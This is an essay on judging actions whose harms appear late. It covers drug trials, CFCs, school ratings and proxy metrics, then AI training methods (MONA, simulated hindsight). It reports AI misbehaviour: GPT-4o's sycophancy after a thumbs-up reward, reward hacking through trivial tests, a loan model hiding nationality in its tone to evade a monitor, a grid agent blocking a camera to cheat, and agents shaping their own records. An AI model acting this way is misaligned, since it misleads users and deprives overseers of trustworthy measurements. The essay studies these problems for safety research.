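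Welsh and colleagues went back to the records between 2016 and 2018, by which time 446 of the 506 men had died. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in age at death, causes of death or the number who died young. When they used 40 instead of 35 as the cut-off for an early death, they counted 18 early deaths in the counselled group and 14 in the other. They concluded that the earlier harm to survival had not lasted into old age.

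This is less reassuring than it sounds. At any given age, men who had had a counsellor died at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.41. The data therefore suggest harm, though not conclusively, and a sizeable harm can't be ruled out. Comparing how many men in each group have died also becomes less informative as they age, because eventually all of them will have died. And the new follow-up covered only deaths, so it didn't retest the findings on crime, drinking and mental illness. After almost eighty years, a fair conclusion is that the programme didn't prevent crime and may have done harm.

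### Chlorofluorocarbons

In all three cases, someone with more patience or better records could have found the harm sooner. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder case. Thomas Midgley and colleagues developed them as refrigerants for General Motors in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs weren't toxic and didn't burn, so they passed the tests that mattered to refrigerator buyers and made kitchens safer.

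CFCs were safe indoors because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The first theory of how sunlight forms the ozone layer dates from 1930, two years after CFCs were invented. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger from CFCs in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

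An evaluator in 1928 could not realistically have predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. A longer trial wouldn't have helped, since every refrigerator in it could have worked perfectly, and there is no second atmosphere to compare with ours. Even without knowing about ozone, the evaluator could have asked where such a long-lasting gas would end up. But nobody knew, and holding back every long-lasting substance for that reason would have left people with refrigerators that used poisonous gases. Because nobody knew, it would have been more practical to keep measuring the gas after its release. That wasn't possible until there was a sensitive enough detector, which James Lovelock used to find CFCs in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s.

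Molina and Rowland were able to warn of ozone loss eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, because by then chemists understood enough to predict the loss. But the two expected it to be gradual and didn't foresee a hole over Antarctica, where reactions on icy clouds speed up the damage. So an action's long-run harms can become easier to judge as knowledge improves, but that knowledge may come decades after the action.

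### How common are serious late harms?

These cases are famous because they went badly, while other drugs have been on sale for fifty years without a scandal. A fair judgment of how common late harms are would have to count every drug, including the uneventful ones. According to the European Medicines Agency's guidance, most side effects seem to first appear, and to be most frequent, in the first few months of treatment.

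*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked safety problems in all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety announcements. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events, though only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

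A newer count, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found safety actions for 130 of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, a lower rate of 23%. Some of these drugs had been on sale for only five years, so the share with safety actions will probably rise.

The rate also depends on what counts as a safety action. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found safety actions for 69% of 52 cancer drugs, but they counted ordinary new label warnings. Without those, the share is at most 23%. Two of the 52 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. Citing Canadian data, Moslemzadeh and colleagues put the share of all new drugs eventually withdrawn at about 4%.

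If a regulator approves 100 new drugs, it can expect to issue a serious new warning about 23 to 32 of them and to see one to four withdrawn from the market. Someone who judged at approval that each drug was worth selling would seldom have to change their mind, since a drug with a new boxed warning is often still the best choice for many patients. But if they also assumed that each drug's important risks were already known, they would be wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. The objection is therefore right that disasters are uncommon, but wrong if it means that early evidence usually settles whether a drug is safe.

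An average over drugs also gives each drug the same weight, whether it has ten thousand users or 80 million. A single drug like rofecoxib can do more harm than many minor drugs combined, so an evaluator who is right 96% of the time can still do badly if the mistakes are large.

These rates may not apply outside medicine. Drugs reach the market only after years of tests on animals and people, which remove many of the dangerous ones, and few other actions are tested as thoroughly. Among 574 studies of crime prevention programmes, 22 (about 4%) reported a harmful effect. But Welsh and colleagues believe their own follow-up is the longest of any preventive programme, so hardly any of the other studies can have run long enough to detect a harm that takes thirty years to appear.

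Low rates may also mean that nobody looked very hard for harms. The FDA required the follow-up studies of 13 of the cancer drugs to include safety analyses. Twelve of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required the analyses because it was already worried about those drugs, but Mooghali and colleagues think active searching may also have uncovered harms that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

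## What happens when an agent is rewarded on the early measurement?

Unlike drugs, people and AI agents can change their behavior in response to a measurement, especially if they are rewarded for a high score. They may find ways to raise the score without improving the outcome it used to predict. A surrogate that has worked for years can then fail, because its good record comes from a time when nobody was trying to raise it.

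Spotify wants listeners to keep using its music service, and people who "like" a song probably intend to come back to it. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg describes how Spotify's product teams might enlarge or animate the like button to get more likes. Some listeners would then press it because it is large and moving, not because they had found a song they loved. They might even leave Spotify sooner if their library fills up with songs they don't much like. Schultzberg has seen changes aimed at an early measurement raise it by 20% while the long-term goal barely moved.

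Sigerson and colleagues report a similar example from an expert at the workshop on online platforms. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that made users more active after 7 days also made them more active after 60. A team that wants to raise the 7-day figure could send everyone a notification every 7 days. The figure would go up, but the notifications wouldn't make the product more useful, so the team would have no reason to expect the usual gain at 60 days.

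Deming, Cohodes and colleagues explain in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* that the value of a reward depends on how closely the measure and the real goal move together at the margin, meaning among the extra things people do because of the reward. Even if past data show that employees who stay for a month usually turn out well, they can't show what happens when a hiring agent, rewarded for one-month retention, delays new employees' worst shifts until the second month.

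### Professors whose students did well at first

Early scores can pick out the wrong people even when no reward depends on them. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam, and the professors divide the marking by question, so none of them can mark their own class more generously. Students must then take further courses that build on calculus, whatever their major.

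*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students to estimate how each calculus professor affected grades in calculus and in later courses. A professor one SD above average at raising calculus grades raised them by about 0.05 SD, and a professor one SD above average at raising later grades raised those by about as much.

But the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.68). Students' ratings of their professors correlated positively with the calculus ranking (0.36) and negatively with the later one (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the students' ratings and seventh for calculus results.

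Students of less experienced instructors tended to get better calculus results, but students of senior professors did better afterwards. All the professors saw the exam in advance. Carrell and West speculate that the less experienced ones may have kept closely to the tested material while the others taught more broadly.

The figure of −0.68 probably overstates the conflict, because it compares rankings of uncertain estimates. When Carrell and West estimated the relationship directly, it was negative but not statistically significant, and their figures imply a correlation of only about −0.15. It is safer to conclude that calculus results were of little or no use for identifying the professors who prepared students well for later courses.

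A university that tried to reward good teaching by promoting professors for high ratings or good exam results would often promote the wrong ones. The study doesn't show how professors would respond, but such a policy would give them another reason to teach to the exam.

### School ratings in Texas

Texas attached rewards and penalties to an early measurement. From 1993 it rated every public school, and a high school's rating depended mainly on how many students passed the state's tenth-grade exams. Local newspapers published the ratings. A school with the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", could face layoffs or closure, and schools could also aim for a higher rating called "Recognized".

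The state raised the pass rates it required over time, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues used this to compare students in the same school who faced different amounts of pressure, and followed them to age 25. Most of the effects were on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

| Effect on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
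|---|---|---|
| Passing the tenth-grade maths exam | +4.7 points | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earning a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

The likely explanation is that the easiest way to improve a rating differed between the two kinds of school. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had 212 students in a typical year group, and only 56% had passed the eighth-grade maths exam, so these schools had to help many students pass to avoid that rating. Schools close to the higher rating had about 114 students per year group, 84% of whom had passed, so a few students could decide the rating.

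Scores from students in special education didn't count towards the rating. In the schools close to a "Recognized" rating, low-scoring students became 2.4 percentage points more likely to be newly classified as needing special education, which more than doubled the usual rate of 2%. Texas also excused these students from the normal graduation requirements. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) say in *When Does Accountability Work?*, their account for general readers, that these students took less demanding courses and learned less.

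An evaluator who distrusted the exam results and checked graduation rates instead would still have missed the harm. Low-scoring students in these schools were, if anything, more likely to finish high school, because more of them received special education diplomas.

The study shows that the same measure can be a good target for one school and a bad one for another. Among low-scoring students, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it can't show whether Texas students would have been better off without ratings.

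Texas later capped enrolment in special education programmes, and this target didn't work well either. After the policy took effect in 2005, students in these programmes became 13% more likely to be removed from them, 2.7% less likely to finish high school and 3.6% less likely to enrol in college, according to the American Economic Association.

Company executives may respond to short-term rewards in a similar way. When their shares vest, they can sell them, so they gain from a high share price at that moment. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) found that companies whose executives have more shares vesting are more likely to buy back stock and to announce takeovers. More vesting was also associated with worse returns for shareholders in the two to three years after a buyback and the four years after a takeover, by which time the executives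 may have sold their shares.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained a chatbot on its users' approval. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on whether users rated responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) points out. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

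Before release, the combined model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them without good reason, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the model.

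OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

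It isn't clear how much of this the thumbs-up reward caused. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the shift worse.

The comparison test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It relied on users' ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used the model. A model that gets better at winning approval will score better on such a test whether or not it has become more helpful. The expert testers were judging something different, which may be why they noticed a problem.

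OpenAI also benefited from a short consequence delay. Flattery is visible in the conversation, so users could complain within days. If the update had made the model slightly too encouraging to people thinking of leaving their jobs, the first clear evidence might have come months later and been hard to separate from everything else that affects a career.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the comparison tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is still a surrogate, and people can remain happy with something that does them no good. For example, many of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study still thought well of their counsellors thirty years later.

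### Well-being after the conversation ends

People now ask chatbots for advice about relationships, habits and difficult decisions, and a good answer may be unwelcome at first. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training a model to improve users' well-being is a credit-assignment problem. The benefits and harms arrive long after the conversation and are hard to observe, while ratings and engagement are available immediately for every response. The model is therefore trained on the ratings and gets no information about which of its earlier answers helped.

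One example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who isn't replying. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. But repeating it every few days for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation. No single answer is bad, so a test that rates one answer at a time won't detect the problem.

There is some evidence that people can approve of an AI system that doesn't improve their well-being. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI system's personal advice but were no better off for it. A company that measured how often users took the advice would have thought it was doing well. Anderson and colleagues also cite a 2026 Science paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for the benefit of others.

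The most alarming evidence, which is also the weakest, comes from journalists. They have reported cases in which users relied more and more on a chatbot over several weeks, lost sleep, withdrew from their families and sometimes ended up in hospital. These reports show that conversations can go badly wrong over a period that a single-session test doesn't cover, but not how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

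That last uncertainty also complicates the credit-assignment argument. People may use chatbots more because they are lonely. If a heavy user feels worse after two months, the company has to find out whether the chatbot contributed before it can work out which answers did. It could test for an effect by randomly assigning users to different versions of the model and later asking them how they feel.

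Critics of long-term measurement think that following up with users would be noisy, biased and a threat to privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and propose surveying only users who have agreed to it, days or weeks later. They argue that the alternative is to keep training on engagement, which also affects people's lives, without anyone checking how. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete. The users who were harmed most may be the least likely to answer a survey, and a few weeks is too short to judge advice about a marriage or a career.

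### How delay makes reward hacking worse

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure in a way its designers did not want. It can happen with no delay, as when a program passes its tests without doing its job. With a long consequence delay, the fault lasts longer and is harder to correct.

Suppose a company retrains its hiring agent every month and rewards it for one-month retention, but considers a hire good only if the person is doing well after two years. OpenAI discovered its mistake within a few days, but this company will have retrained its agent about 24 times before it can check the first month's hires. If one of the agent's habits raises one-month retention without improving the hires, training will have strengthened that habit repeatedly by then.

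The evidence is also out of date when it arrives. The two-year results describe hires made by the original agent, but the company has since retrained it 24 times. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar problem on online platforms, where a surrogate learned from old notification experiments can stop working as teams change the kinds of notifications they test.

Meanwhile everyone has good reason to trust the measure, because it is going up and nothing contradicts it. Schultzberg points out that companies often judge teams quarterly. A team can win praise for raising the early measure and be working on something else by the time anyone learns that the increase didn't matter.

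A long delay also gives an agent more influence over the evidence, because evaluators depend on records made along the way and the agent may be the one keeping them. A hiring agent might write the interview notes, classify the reasons people leave and decide which vacancies count as filled. The Texas schools improved their ratings partly by changing which students counted. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training will favour ways of keeping records that lead to higher scores.

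More capable agents make this worse, since they can find more ways to raise a score and better predict what their evaluators will look at. The company can still check the records against something the agent doesn't control, such as payroll data, but only if it has kept that data from the start.

### How much optimisation a measure can take

Early measurements can still be worth rewarding. In the Texas schools at risk of the lowest rating, pressure to raise exam results led to more college degrees and higher earnings. Netflix makes most of its decisions correctly from two weeks of data. Defenders argue that imperfect measures remain useful as long as nobody optimizes for them too hard, and simple arithmetic supports this up to a point.

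Suppose an agent compares plans and picks the one with the highest early score. Each plan's score is its real value plus luck, and both have an SD of 1. If nothing else affects the score, choosing from more plans always raises the average real value of the chosen plan. The highest-scoring of 10 plans has an average real value of 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has 2.3. The chosen plan's score is, on average, twice its real value, but plans with higher scores still tend to be better.

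Now suppose one plan in 1,000 is a trick that scores 10 but has a real value of −5. An agent that comes across a trick will choose it.

| Plans compared | Chance of finding a trick | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With 10 or 100 plans, the measure does more good than harm. With 1,000, the score nearly doubles while the real value becomes negative. A sample of 100 past plans usually contains no tricks, so the correlation between its scores and real values would not reveal this problem.

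So the defence holds for limited optimisation, but the limit depends on how common the tricks are and how widely the agent searches, and the company knows neither in advance. The most direct sign that it has passed the limit is that gains in the early measurement stop producing the later gains they used to. Schultzberg recommends checking for this with a comparison group. Spotify often leaves 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after it releases a change, then compares how many users in each group still use the service.

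A second measurement that nobody is rewarded for can give an earlier warning. The share of Texas tenth-graders who passed the maths exam rose from 57% to 78% in six years. Deming and colleagues note that such rapid gains are hard to interpret, because research on high-stakes testing has found that scores often rise sharply on the exam that counts but only slightly or not at all on a different exam covering similar material. A widening gap between two such measurements suggests that people are learning to raise the score instead of improving what it measures. Unease among experienced people who look at the work directly, as OpenAI's testers did, suggests the same thing.

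A six-week comparison can't reveal a harm that takes two years to appear, and a second measurement stops being independent once someone starts rewarding the agent on it. The company also has to repeat these checks whenever it upgrades the agent. In the invented example, an agent that compares 100 plans would pass a properly run two-year trial most of the time. An upgraded agent that compares 1,000 would earn higher scores from the first month and probably do harm.

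## Can an agent be trained for long tasks without waiting for the outcome?

A company that distrusts early measurements could reward its hiring agent only for how its hires are doing after two years. The agent would hardly learn anything, because reinforcement learning often takes thousands of rounds of trial and error, and even 1,000 two-year rounds would take 2,000 years. Running many copies of the agent in parallel would collect more data in each round but wouldn't make the rounds shorter.

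The agent would also learn little from each round. In two years it might make 50,000 decisions and then receive one score for all of them. If that score is just "good" or "bad", it carries at most one bit of information, and some of that reflects luck.

Instead of waiting for new outcomes, a developer could use historical records, and could plausibly collect 10,000 one-year business plans whose results are already known. But managers who chose bold plans probably differed in other ways from those who chose cautious ones, so differences in results can't be attributed to the plans alone. The records also contain no plans that only an AI agent would have thought of. Developers therefore need a substitute for the outcome.

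### Practising on short tasks

The simplest substitute is to train the agent on tasks with quick results, some of them simulated, and rely on its skills carrying over to long ones. People often do the same: a new manager who has never run a two-year project has already learned to plan, explain things and follow instructions through shorter tasks. An agent that has learned to reason well about code and simulated businesses may need little practice at real long projects.

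Researchers disagree more about what the agent would use the skill for than about whether the skill would carry over. Optimists expect an agent trained on a wide range of instructions to learn to follow instructions in general, since that is what the training tasks share. They doubt that it would learn to optimize a narrow measure such as reported crime, because reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, which leaves no obvious habit to carry over. The agent is also bad at fooling people early in training, so the easiest way for it to earn a high rating is to do what they ask.

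Sceptics reply that the agent could just as well learn to do whatever people would rate highly. On short tasks, where the overseer can see the result, this looks the same as following instructions, but it earns more reward when the overseer makes mistakes. The difference may matter only on a two-year task, when the company has no early way to tell which of the two the agent learned. The company could then have an agent that plans competently over two years without having tested what goal the agent is pursuing.

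A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, but two years is only 24 times as long as a month. On a logarithmic scale, an agent that can handle tasks lasting from a second to a month has already covered most of the range from a second to two years. This makes it plausible that its planning skill will generalize to two-year tasks, but a habit of pleasing its evaluators could also generalize to them.

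Optimists also point out that a company can examine an agent in use far more carefully than it can examine each training example. Thousands of people could spend years studying the effects of an important system. Since nobody trained the agent on their verdicts, it has had little chance to learn how to fool them. Sceptics answer that developers will keep the agents that pass such examinations and discard the rest, which is also a kind of training.

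That kind of selection is weak when each round takes a year. Because yearly results arrive so slowly, they are useless for training and hard to game, but they are also slow to correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal.

### Process supervision

In 2022 the research organisation Ought argued that developers should use process supervision, which means rewarding an agent for steps that look right in themselves instead of for its outcomes. One of Ought's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

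Someone first has to break the long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. For example, it would take a long time to find out whether iron supplements help a particular person by following their health, but a reader can quickly judge whether an AI system searched for the right studies, threw out the badly designed ones and summarised the rest fairly. People can demonstrate each of these short tasks and rate an agent's attempts at them. Breaking up the long task is itself a short task, so an agent can learn to do that too.

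Ought claimed that this approach lets people use AI for tasks where outcome data are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather, such as forecasting a vaccine's long-term consequences or choosing a policy. It also claimed that the approach removes the outcome measure that an agent might otherwise learn to game. This helps only partly, because the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good.

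Ought also worried that training on outcomes tends to replace more structured methods. If a system is made of well-understood parts, training them all together on one measure will almost always raise the system's score on that measure, but the parts then stop doing separate jobs that people can check. Ought said this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end performed much better than more structured ones and replaced them. It thought either method could still prevail for other tasks, and suggested combining the two. For example, a business adviser could shortlist decisions that look about equally good to a human supervisor, then use a prediction of long-term results to choose between them.

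The recent progress in mathematics and coding, much of it from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, fits Ought's worry. Nobody can train quickly on slow outcomes, so the likelier rival to process supervision for those tasks is training on an early measurement. After a month, a supplier can point to an impressive rise in one-month retention, but it has no equally simple way to show that an agent takes sensible steps.

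A more basic problem is that sensible steps can lead to a bad result. Doctors who gave flecainide to heart attack survivors could defend each step of their reasoning, and an overseer rating that reasoning in 1985 would probably have approved it. Telescope engineers can rely on their steps because they know the physics that connects those steps to the result. In medicine and hiring, people are often unsure of that connection.

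### MONA

Even with a good way to rate each step, an agent trained to maximise the total of its ratings may learn to use early steps to make high ratings easier to get later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to avoid this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises

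r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for a step, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number no larger than 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An action that earns nothing today can still come out on top if it leads to high rewards later. Myopic optimisation keeps only the reward for the current step:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

On its own, this gives the agent no reason to prepare for anything. MONA therefore adds foresight approval, an overseer's rating of a step by its expected future value, given before any results are seen. Training then maximises

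rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose the hiring agent has to choose a form for recording why people leave. A detailed form earns 3 points now and a vague one earns 2. With the vague form, nobody can trace failed hires back to the agent's decisions, so the agent's later ratings total 9 points, compared with 5 for the detailed form. If later points count fully, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the vague form by 11 to 8. Under MONA, an overseer might estimate the future value of the detailed form at 5 points and the vague one at 4, so the detailed form scores higher, 8 to 6. This works as long as the overseer sees no good reason for the vague form, even if the overseer doesn't notice that it hides the agent's role in failed hires.

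Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same ratings for both methods. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

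In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that hid information about applicants' nationality in its tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances more doubtfully. The monitor imposed almost no penalties. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

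The third setting was a simple game on a grid. The agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would detect the block and end the game. It could cheat by blocking the camera's view and pushing in a second block. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original experiment's data that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

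These are good results, but none of the tests had consequences that took long to appear. The language-model tests had two steps each, and the researchers could check the true result immediately. The results are therefore evidence that MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but not that an overseer can tell what a step will lead to in two years.

### What MONA needs from its overseer

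MONA works less well when the overseer's foresight is poor. In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval, and the agent that optimised a single step completed the task less reliably. Letting the agent optimise over several steps helped, but with too many steps it cheated again. Even with large errors, they could find a step count at which the agent did well without cheating. However, they knew what cheating looked like, and a company with a new kind of agent might not.

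Heath tried replacing the perfect approval with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath thinks the agent hadn't trained for long enough, since that run used 1,536 training steps and the original experiment used about a million. If so, the lack of cheating isn't very reassuring, because the agent had little chance to learn how to cheat.

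The approval also has to be independent of what the agent's actions lead to. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make the final decision and used the score of that decision as the approval. The cheating came back because the agent learned to write in a tone that influenced the fixed copy.

Expert forecasts can cause the same problem if they predict the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who sets the approval using a prediction market, where traders bet on the agent's final reward. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in the text would bet on a high reward, so the overseer would approve the trick without knowing about it.

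MONA does not protect against cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter a user in one reply, and a hiring agent can write a misleading summary of one candidate. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and they think single-step cheating is often easier to detect than multi-step cheating.

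The agent also won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later saw was brilliant. An overseer would have rated that move low. Farquhar and colleagues think this limitation is worth accepting when a hidden failure could be serious enough. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

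Giving up surprising strategies may be a smaller loss for long-horizon actions than it sounds. AlphaGo could learn surprising moves because a game of Go ends quickly and has a clear winner. An agent can't learn a surprising two-year hiring strategy from its results if nobody has time to wait for them. MONA gives up that strategy, but ordinary reinforcement learning probably wouldn't find it either.

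### Simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite concern about foresight. If people rate an AI system by what they expect to happen, the system can earn higher ratings by making them too optimistic. For example, a shopping chatbot can please a customer by falsely saying that a television has the resolution they want, and the customer won't discover the error until the television arrives.

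Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating of a chatbot until after a simulated result. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model checks whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. An evaluator sees this result before rating the chatbot, which then trains on the ratings.

Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each shopper had a requirement and a choice of three products. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A shopper who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

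One experiment trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, as a chatbot, with a larger model acting as the customer and evaluator. When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' outcomes scored −0.71. When the evaluator saw simulated results before rating, the chatbot's rating fell to 0.41 and the score for customers' outcomes rose to 0.18.

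Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to one of two chatbots, both versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
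| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopper's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots similarly before they knew the result, but they made much better decisions with the one trained on simulated hindsight, even though the customers in its training were also simulated. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters.

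The simulation's task was easy, however, because it could look up a television's resolution in the product description. A company that wants to know how a new employee will perform in two years has no such description to consult. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex processes with many stages.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are less dangerous than errors in people's expectations. What the chatbot says can change a customer's expectations, but the simulator works out the result without access to the conversation, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort how the simulator models the world. When they used the small chatbot model as its own simulator, customers still scored 0.12, only slightly worse than the 0.18 with the larger simulator.

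This argument covers deception better than it covers bad plans. If a simulator overrates confident candidates, a hiring agent trained on its results will learn to prefer them, without misleading anyone. The more plans the agent tries, the more likely it is to find those that the simulator overrates most. A simulator built by cardiologists in 1985 would probably have wrongly predicted that flecainide saved lives, and an AI doctor trained on it would have prescribed the drug confidently.

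Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to the true value. If an evaluator sees N steps into the future, the error in comparing two systems is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, seeing one month ahead leaves a possible error of 8.1 times the range of a month's reward. Seeing 24 months ahead reduces it to about 0.7 times that range. But the result assumes that the evaluator sees those months accurately, and the error shrinks because later months count for less. With this γ, a cancer that appears 20 years after treatment would count for almost nothing, so the formula could give a small error even if the evaluator missed the harm from a drug like DES.

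Farquhar and colleagues think foresight is safer than hindsight for future systems with superhuman abilities, because feedback based on results can reward tricks that take several steps. They would use other methods against flattery and similar single-step tricks. Both groups identify a real problem, and the better choice depends on the task. Simulated hindsight suits a shopping chatbot, because its advice has simple consequences and the main risk is that it flatters the user. MONA looks safer for a hiring agent that can shape its own records over two years, provided that somebody can judge the agent's actions reasonably well without seeing their results.

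### How good is human foresight?

People can forecast the results of some experiments quite well, especially when researchers average the forecasts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and other people to predict how 15 treatments, mostly different incentives, would affect effort on a simple task. The task was to press the A and B keys quickly, and 208 experts made forecasts (Chicago Booth, *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better*). The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

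The details are less encouraging for training an agent. The experts were more accurate than non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the treatments from worst to best, which is what an overseer choosing between two steps most needs to do. Academic rank and field didn't predict who would be accurate, but DellaVigna and Pope could use other signs, such as the effort people put in, to pick out a group of non-experts who outperformed the experts.

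*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a broader study of forecasts for 100 research projects, supports much of this. The average forecast again predicted a treatment's effect quite well, although people tended to overestimate effects. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. So a company would do better to average several overseers' ratings and scale them down than to rely on one confident specialist.

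Forecasts don't have to be very good to be useful. Suppose an agent proposes ten possible steps, and the correlation between the overseer's ratings and the steps' true values is only 0.3. If both follow a bell curve, the step with the highest rating will on average be 0.46 standard deviations better than one chosen at random. With perfect foresight, it would be 1.54 standard deviations better. Over thousands of steps, the smaller gain is still worth having.

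This works if the overseer's errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out, while errors that many overseers share don't. For example, if every overseer thinks that people with gaps in their work history make poor employees, training will reinforce that belief at every step.

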